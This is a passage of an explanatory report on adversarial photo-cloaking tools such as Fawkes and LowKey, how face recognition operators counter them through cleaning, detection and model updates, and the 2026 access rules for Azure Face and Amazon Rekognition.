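Cleaning also made query attacks noisier. Ren and colleagues tested a search that starts from a heavily changed image. After 10,000 steps, the typical change per pixel value was about 19 times as large with cleaning as without it, and about three times as large as after only 1,000 steps against the undefended model. A defence that doesn't stop an attack can therefore still make it slower or more visible.

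### Cleaning in front of commercial services

A customer can add a cleaning step before sending photos to a commercial service, because cleaning doesn't need access to the recognition model. Ren and colleagues tried this with four services, using a public collection of altered photos that had already fooled all four. The table gives the share of same-person pairs that each service accepted at two thresholds, where it wrongly accepts 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 pairs of different people.

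| Service | 1 in 100, no cleaning | 1 in 100, cleaned | 1 in 1,000, no cleaning | 1 in 1,000, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10.2% | 85.8% | 2.9% | 69.0% |
| Microsoft | 13.0% | 65.4% | 5.4% | 40.3% |
| Baidu | 11.2% | 64.9% | 2.5% | 41.0% |
| Face++ | 11.6% | 63.8% | 3.1% | 43.7% |

These are large gains, but at the stricter threshold three of the services still rejected more than half of the same-person pairs. Azure's default threshold is even stricter, at an expected 1 false match in 100,000. The test also favoured the defence, because whoever altered the photos didn't know they would be cleaned.

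The loss of accuracy depends on how closely the incoming photos resemble those used to find the patterns. Ren and colleagues took patterns from one collection and applied them to another that included faces in profile. With ArcFace, the equal error rate on unaltered photos rose from 3.29% to 20.28%. A service that receives photos from many cameras and angles could lose far more legitimate matches than it would at the 1.95% error rate in the earlier table. The method also converts photos to greyscale.

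Computation is probably a smaller problem. Rebuilding a 112-by-112 greyscale crop takes at most about 63 million multiplications, while a large recognition network needs billions. Most of the added work comes from the network that chooses the patterns, which has to run on every photo. If it takes as long as recognition itself, 9 to 15 milliseconds, a service that processes 100 million photos a day would need roughly 10 to 17 more machines running around the clock.

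### Spotting altered photos

An operator can also check photos for alterations. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a general image-recognition network to tell altered photos from unaltered ones, using photos of 25 people, and tested it on 20 others. For both Fawkes and LowKey, the network found 99.8% of the altered photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were altered.

The detector was trained on examples made with the same tools at their strongest settings, so it might miss perturbations that are fainter or made with an unfamiliar tool. But a detector can also find regular patterns that people can't see, so making the noise less visible doesn't necessarily hide it from software.

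The harm from a false alarm depends on what the operator does next. Someone building a gallery from scraped photos can discard the flagged ones and keep any unaltered photos of the same person, since losing 0.2% of the unaltered photos hardly matters. Having people review every flagged photo takes more work. Suppose 1 in 1,000 incoming photos is altered and the detector makes errors at the same rate as in the test. Out of a million photos, it would flag about 1,000 altered ones and 2,000 unaltered ones, so two-thirds of the alarms would be false. Checking all the flagged photos at 30 seconds each would take 25 hours.

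Visible noise makes the reviewer's job easier. When Janssen and Carton used Fawkes at its high setting, they saw blue spots that a viewer might mistake for bruises and, on a photo taken in poor light, a rectangular overlay around the face that clearly suggests editing. A reviewer can then ask for another photo or compare the faces by eye. The perturbation then offers little protection, because these tools deliberately leave the face recognisable to people.

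Detecting that a photo has been altered can harm the person in it even if the photo never produces a match. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that police might take an interest in people for having altered their photos.

### Model updates, from Face-Off to the Azure change

A provider's model update can defeat old perturbations even if it wasn't intended to. In August 2020, Chandrasekaran and colleagues checked for this by resubmitting the images they had made for their August 2018 tests. The images still lowered match scores on Azure, Rekognition and Face++, to varying degrees, and stronger amplification still worked better.

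They conclude that the providers had not added defences against such images, which goes a little further than the evidence. The images showed a single celebrity and included heavily amplified versions that might overwhelm a modest defence. The repeat test does show that old perturbations still had some effect after two years of possible updates.

On 28 January 2021, about six months after releasing Fawkes, its makers reported a significant change to Azure's underlying model, including general improvements, in a website statement that Janssen and Carton quote. Their tests also seemed to indicate that Azure "has been trained to lower the efficacy of the specific version of Fawkes" then in public use. This is consistent with Janssen and Carton's own test on Azure, in which cloaking prevented none of 31 identifications.

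It is less certain that Microsoft deliberately targeted Fawkes. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that the original version of Fawkes failed against every model they tried except the one it used as a surrogate, even though none of those models had been trained to resist it. A routine switch to a different model could have had the same effect on Azure.

Fawkes' makers released a major update in April 2021. According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026), the tool had more than 840,000 downloads by May 2022, when it received its last update. BGR says it is unclear whether Fawkes still works against current systems.

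The tests from 2025 and 2026 described earlier suggest that commercial services now resist older tools such as Fawkes and OPOM, but not the best new attacks. An operator could also clean photos with restoration networks like those of Zhang, Yang and colleagues, which removed most of Fawkes' protection in laboratory tests.

In 2022 Microsoft announced limits on access to its face recognition as part of an update to its Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for developing AI. The limits don't show how well the technology withstands altered photos, but they make it harder for attackers to send queries. They also deter independent researchers such as Chow and colleagues, and outsiders learn about the services' robustness mainly from tests like theirs.

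### A posted photo can't be updated

The Azure change points to a more general problem, which is that people who alter photos before posting them can't improve the perturbation once a company has copied the photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that this gives the operator a permanent advantage.

The contest can be modeled as a game played in rounds. In each round, people alter their new photos with the best tool available, and the operator of the face recognition service adds those photos to its collection. Suppose that in round five the operator finds a model that withstands every tool used up to round three. The operator can then build its gallery from the photos of the first three rounds and ignore the later ones. The better tools of rounds four and five don't help anyone whose earlier photos are in the collection.

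A person who perturbs their photos needs the perturbation to work on every future model for as long as their face stays recognisable. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite earlier work in which photos of people at 20 were enough to recognise them at 30. The operator of the recognition service needs to succeed only once, and doesn't have to know which tools people used. Janssen and Carton compare this to storing encrypted messages until someone finds a way to break the encryption.

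The updated version of Fawkes prevented every correct identification on its surrogate model if all of a person's posted photos carried the new cloak. When half of them still carried the original cloak, the model's error rate was only 6%, so people who had used the first version couldn't regain their protection by switching to the second.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used ordinary object recognition to test whether perturbations generally weaken with time, because many models from different years are available in that field. Perturbations they computed on four leading models from around 2015 worked well on other models of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones.

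A newer model isn't always safer, though. LowKey still worked against MagFace, which appeared two months later, and Face-Off's images still fooled three services after two years. The argument holds as long as a suitable model eventually appears, even if some updates don't help the operator.

The operator also loses little by waiting, provided it has kept the photos and not just their embeddings. Clearview AI had about 3 billion images in 2020. At 9 to 15 milliseconds per face, computing new embeddings for that many faces would take one machine 10 to 17 months, or 100 machines three to five days.

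The argument is weaker for probe images. An operator has to choose a model before the photo arrives, and the attacker can then adapt to it, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that the attacker has the advantage. But an operator that stores the probe image can search again later with a better model.

Even a perfect tool would come too late for many people, because unaltered photos of them are already online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that one unaltered photo among those a person had posted greatly weakened the protection. An operator could build its gallery from photos posted before the first of these tools came out. Such a gallery would miss people who had no photos online by then, including most of today's children.

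### Is it still worth making scraping harder?

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws, not image-altering tools, to protect them from face recognition. The makers of Fawkes had already made a more modest case for such tools. In August 2020, the University of Chicago computer science department's news service said cloaking would make face recognition without consent harder and more expensive. Ben Zhao, one of the makers, expected countermeasures in the short term but thought such tools would remain important.

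Emily Wenger defended the tools on similar grounds in May 2021, after the Azure change. UChicago CS reported that Wenger thought regulation might help in the long run but expected companies to exploit loopholes. Wenger also expected a gap to remain between what the law allows and what people want, and said that "tools like Fawkes fill that gap."

This reply is reasonable if the goal is to delay or discourage some operators. A protester may need protection for only a few months, and a small company may not bother to retrain its model, so imperfect protection can still help.

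The weakness of the reply is that users spend time on every photo, while the operator can train a model against a tool once and then apply it to everyone who used that tool. Half a million downloads of the same program make that training more worthwhile.

Tools that work differently for each user could raise the operator's costs. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that secret random choices for each person might prevent a model trained on one user's perturbations from resisting another's. In 2021, they called designing such an attack an open problem. ARFP, the 2026 tool described earlier, uses a secret key and resisted restoration well in laboratory tests. With either approach, a later model could still recognize faces despite the perturbation.

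Whether an imperfect tool helps also depends on what people would otherwise do. Someone who would have posted the photos anyway may gain some protection, but may attract attention if an operator detects the alteration. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues are more concerned about privacy-conscious people who would have kept their photos offline but now post them because they trust the tool. If a later model recognises those photos, these people are worse off than they would have been without it.

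## When visible noise and delay matter in practice

Visible noise matters only if someone looks at the image. Noise that would spoil a profile photo is harmless in a file that only software reads. Delay is a problem only if someone is waiting for the image. Thirty seconds of computing is a minor nuisance for one profile photo, but it rules out live video.

| Use | Who sees the altered image | How long the attacker can wait | What failure costs |
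|---|---|---|---|
| Posting a portrait | Friends, colleagues and strangers | Minutes, or overnight | The photo may identify the person for years |
| Protecting a large album | Mostly the owner, family and friends | Hours or days for the whole album | A few missed photos can undo much of the protection |
| Altering live video | Everyone watching | About 33 milliseconds per frame, at 30 frames a second | One recognisable frame may be enough |
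| Submitting an image to an automated identity check | Possibly nobody, or a reviewer | Depends on the check | A rejection, and perhaps an investigation |

### One portrait

Visible noise matters most in portraits, because the face fills the picture and many viewers know it well. Most people in the Face-Off study apparently refused to post any of the altered portraits they saw.

Delay hardly matters for profile photos. Somebody who changes theirs four times a year would wait about two minutes a year for LowKey, so a longer search makes sense if it allows fainter noise.

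Moving a photo between devices can be more inconvenient than waiting for the computation. BGR points out that Fawkes users have to move a picture to a computer and alter it there before sharing it, which is impractical for a photo they want to post immediately.

A failed alteration is also hard to notice, since a company that recognises the face has no reason to tell the person. BGR suggests giving a chatbot the original and cloaked photos and asking whether they show the same person. This is a poor test because the chatbot's answer is weak evidence of how a dedicated face recognition model would score the pair, and the user has to upload the unaltered photo to another company.

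### A whole album

Processing a whole album can take a long time, although running many photos together reduces the time per photo. Janssen and Carton ran Fawkes at its weakest setting on a laptop with a modest graphics card. One photo took 90 seconds, including about half a minute for the program to start, and ten took 160. Each extra photo added about 8 seconds, so at that rate an album of 500 would take a little over an hour. But the weakest setting prevented no identifications in their test on Azure, and the strongest could take longer because it allows up to 500 search steps per photo instead of 20.

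Rajabi, Bobba and colleagues (2021), in *On the (Im)Practicality of Adversarial Perturbation for Image Privacy*, considered people who keep their photos on a sharing or storage platform and don't want the platform to recognise the faces. They set six requirements for a practical tool:

- It works without any knowledge of the platform's model, and without queries to it.
- People can still recognise the altered photos and browse through them normally.
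- The owner can undo the change and get back the original with little or no loss of quality, but the platform can't.
- Making the perturbation takes little computing and little training data.
- Whatever the owner must keep in order to undo the changes takes up little space, however many photos there are.
- The tool works with existing platforms and needs no help from them.

The third requirement makes visible noise much less of a problem. If the owner can remove the perturbation later, the stored copy only has to be recognisable, and Rajabi and colleagues accept that perturbations strong enough to fool a hidden model will usually be visible. But friends who view the photos on the platform would still see the noise unless they can remove it too.

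To undo the change, users would have to save a separate perturbation for every photo. This would take nearly as much space as saving the originals, which would defeat the purpose of using the platform. Rajabi and colleagues therefore built two tools that avoid this problem. One learns a single pattern for many photos, using three small networks that each recognise only ten people. The other blends semi-transparent images over each photo in a way that depends on a secret key, and needs no training. They report success rates above 85% for the first tool and above 90% for the second against face recognition models, including one from the online service Clarifai. They also found an effective countermeasure to the first tool.

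Computing time matters much more to a platform that wants to protect all its users. Rajabi and colleagues cite an estimate that people share more than 1.8 billion photos a day on social networks. At 8 seconds per photo, altering them all would take more than 160,000 laptops like Janssen and Carton's, running around the clock. A one-pass generator as fast as ReFace's would need about 60 graphics cards, if every photo held one face and finding the faces took no time.

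### Photos the tools can't reach

Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2021) point out in *FoggySight* that even people who alter their own albums perfectly can't change photos that a company has already copied, and have little control over photos that others take of them. Evtimov and colleagues found that altering only future photos gave no meaningful protection while some unaltered ones remained in the gallery.

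In one proposed defense, volunteers alter photos of themselves so that the embeddings land close to the average embedding of the person they want to protect, and then post the altered photos. When someone searches for that person, the closest matches are mostly volunteers.

The number of these decoys the volunteers need depends on what they know about the model. Suppose a gallery holds 20 unaltered photos of Ana. If the volunteers can inspect the model, they need two to four decoys for each photo, or 40 to 80 in total. Evtimov and colleagues couldn't inspect Azure's model, and they needed 36 decoys per unaltered photo for the scheme to be really effective, which would be 720 for Ana. They also raised the perturbation bound from 0.04 to 0.5, which let them change each pixel value by more than 12 times as much. At its best, the scheme cut Azure's rate of correct identification to below 10%.

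FoggySight therefore puts the visible noise in the volunteers' photos instead of the protected person's, and the volunteers have to post those photos under their own names. They also take a risk, because a search for Ana may point to a volunteer who supplies too many of her decoys. If each volunteer supplied two decoys, Ana would need 360 volunteers.

The experiments covered only 19 people with 50 photos each. Evtimov and colleagues say the scheme is not enough for people who must not be found. The best protection for those people is still to keep their photos out of the database.

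### Live video

People can alter the video they send from their own computer, for example in a video call, but not the footage from a street camera.

At 30 frames a second, an attack that computes a new perturbation for every frame has about 33 milliseconds for each one. LowKey takes about 30 seconds per frame, so it would need 15 hours for one minute of video. ReFace's generator is fast enough, but only on a graphics card. A reusable mask takes almost no time to apply, but it tends to fail when the head turns, which happens often in a conversation.

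Noise may also be easier to see in video than in a still photo. Noise that changes between frames would flicker, and noise that stays in one place on the screen would look like dirt on the lens as the face moves.

The operator can treat the video as a series of photos. In its transparency note for Azure Face customers, Microsoft counts a single frame from a live camera as an image, although the service doesn't work on large-scale live camera streams. AWS closed Rekognition's streaming video feature to new customers from 30 April 2026 and refers them to instructions for analysing individual frames, according to its notice *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*.

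This gives the operator many chances to find a match. Suppose a perturbation prevents a match in 99% of frames, and the operator checks one frame a second. If the frames were independent, the chance of avoiding a match for one minute would be 55%. The real chance is probably higher, because similar frames tend to succeed or fail together, but a success rate that is excellent for photos may still be poor for video. The commercial tests in earlier sections all used still images, so they don't show how well these methods would work in a live call.

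### Who notices in an identity check?

Microsoft's examples of identity checks include opening an account, verifying a worker and taking part in an online assessment. If software makes the whole decision, a person may never look at the image. In that case, visible noise doesn't disadvantage whoever submits it.

Microsoft advises customers to avoid using Azure Face where no person or second method of verification is available. It says this protects people the system wrongly rejects, who might otherwise lose access to essential services. If a customer follows this advice by sending only rejected images to a reviewer, nobody would look at the accepted ones.

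Someone might look at the image later, for example during a fraud investigation, but only if it still exists. Microsoft deletes images once it has converted them to embeddings, so the customer decides whether to keep copies. Detection software can also flag an altered image even if no person looks at it.

People who alter photos for privacy can run into trouble with these checks too. If somebody submits a cloaked headshot for a staff pass, the entrance camera may fail to recognise them. In that case a human reviewer helps them, since they really are the employee.

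### What industry staff fear

In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked people in industry whether attacks become more dangerous as they become harder to see. They recruited participants in the US, China and Australia through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid each $20 for a survey of up to half an hour. They report 40 participants, but their table of ages and jobs adds up to 50, and some of their percentages, such as 96%, are possible with 50 people but not with 40. The table lists 39 algorithm or testing engineers and ten managers.

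The participants saw examples of several types of attack, with short descriptions and success rates. One type limited the pixel changes to keep them hard to see, as PGD does. The others had no such limit and were generally easier to notice. Most participants considered the unlimited types more harmful in real settings (78%) and easier to carry out (98%). The three types they rated most harmful were also the three they rated most noticeable, and they rated the limited type lowest on both measures.

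Cao and colleagues also asked what makes an attack a serious threat. Everyone they asked chose low equipment cost, and over 90% chose simple equipment and the ability to produce many altered images quickly. Cao and colleagues conclude that visible attacks that are easy to launch threaten commercial systems more than imperceptible attacks do. They propose judging an attack by how little expertise it needs, how quickly people can learn it, and how cheap and easy it is to run.

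The survey supports a narrower conclusion because its visible attacks were also the simple ones, so the effects of visibility and simplicity can't be separated. The most likely explanation is that visibility makes little difference to these engineers because many of their systems, such as automatic door entry, run unattended. This explanation doesn't extend to portraits, where the person who alters the photo is usually the one who objects to the noise.

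Caution is also warranted because the participants' work included self-driving cars, virtual reality and health care as well as face recognition. The attack they rated most threatening was also one that Cao and colleagues had designed and described to them. In the best laboratory conditions, it got past a complete recognition system 88% of the time. In a small test on two commercial products it had not been tuned for, it fooled the check for a real face only 10.6% and 3.2% of the time.

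Half the participants said that customers had already reported problems, but the paper says in one place that these reports were about perceptible attacks and in another that they were about adversarial attacks in general. This inconsistency weakens what would otherwise be the most useful finding, since it concerns real events. More than half, including all the managers, also said that companies shouldn't underestimate the harm from attacks with small pixel changes.

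### The tools in 2026

People who want to alter their own photos still have the same two well-known programs, both several years old.

| | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Windows, Mac and Linux computers | On its makers' website |
| Phone app | None | None needed, if the site works in a phone's browser |
| Still available | Yes, in early 2026 | Yes, in November 2025 |
| Last update | May 2022 | No date on the site's main page |
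| Usage | More than 840,000 downloads by May 2022 | No figures on the site's main page |

The Fawkes details come from BGR. The Fawkes download count doesn't show how many people still use the program, or how many altered more than one photo. People can use LowKey on its website without installing anything, but they have to send its operators their unaltered photos and an email address.

Neither program suits the way most people share photos, which is to take them on a phone and post them within minutes. Fawkes is a reasonable choice for an album already stored on a computer, though it may no longer work.

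### Who can use Azure Face and Rekognition

Since 21 June 2022, customers have needed Microsoft's approval to use Azure Face for identification or verification, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022). Only customers and partners who work directly with a Microsoft account team are eligible. They must choose from a list of permitted uses, and Microsoft decides at its sole discretion. Customers can detect whether a photo contains a face without registering.

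The commercial uses Microsoft permits include checking identities, controlling entry to buildings, finding duplicate or blocked users, and searching media archives for a face. Public bodies may also use the service to find missing people, respond to life-threatening emergencies, or help prosecute or defend a suspect already in custody. Microsoft bans all use by or for US police departments. It also bans police anywhere in the world from using real-time recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings.

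Rekognition is easier to get because it remains open to new customers, apart from streaming video and bulk image analysis. AWS mainly restricts how they use it. Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021) reported that Amazon stopped police use of its face recognition in June 2020, at first for one year, and in May 2021 extended the halt until further notice. The AWS service terms of May 2026 still bar police departments from using face comparison in criminal investigations, except to help find missing people. When other law enforcement agencies use it in such investigations, a trained person must examine the evidence independently before anyone acts on an identification that could affect civil liberties. Customers must also get any legally required consent from the people in their images.

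These rules make the published tests less relevant to the threat that most people who post portraits have in mind. Microsoft's list of permitted uses does not include identifying strangers from scraped photos, and the companies best known for doing so, such as Clearview AI and PimEyes, offer their own searches. A cloak that works against Azure may or may not work against those searches.

The rules also depend on customers following them. Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* reports that in August 2026, a St. Louis man who had spent 17 months in jail added AWS to a lawsuit over his arrest. Police had run a face search on a grainy image of a masked suspect, and the lawsuit alleges that the search used Rekognition. The crime took place in December 2020, so the search came after Amazon's halt had begun. AWS told Biometric Update that its terms prohibit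 this use but allow some other police uses. It said it doesn't look at customers' content without their agreement, so it doesn't know how the department used the service.
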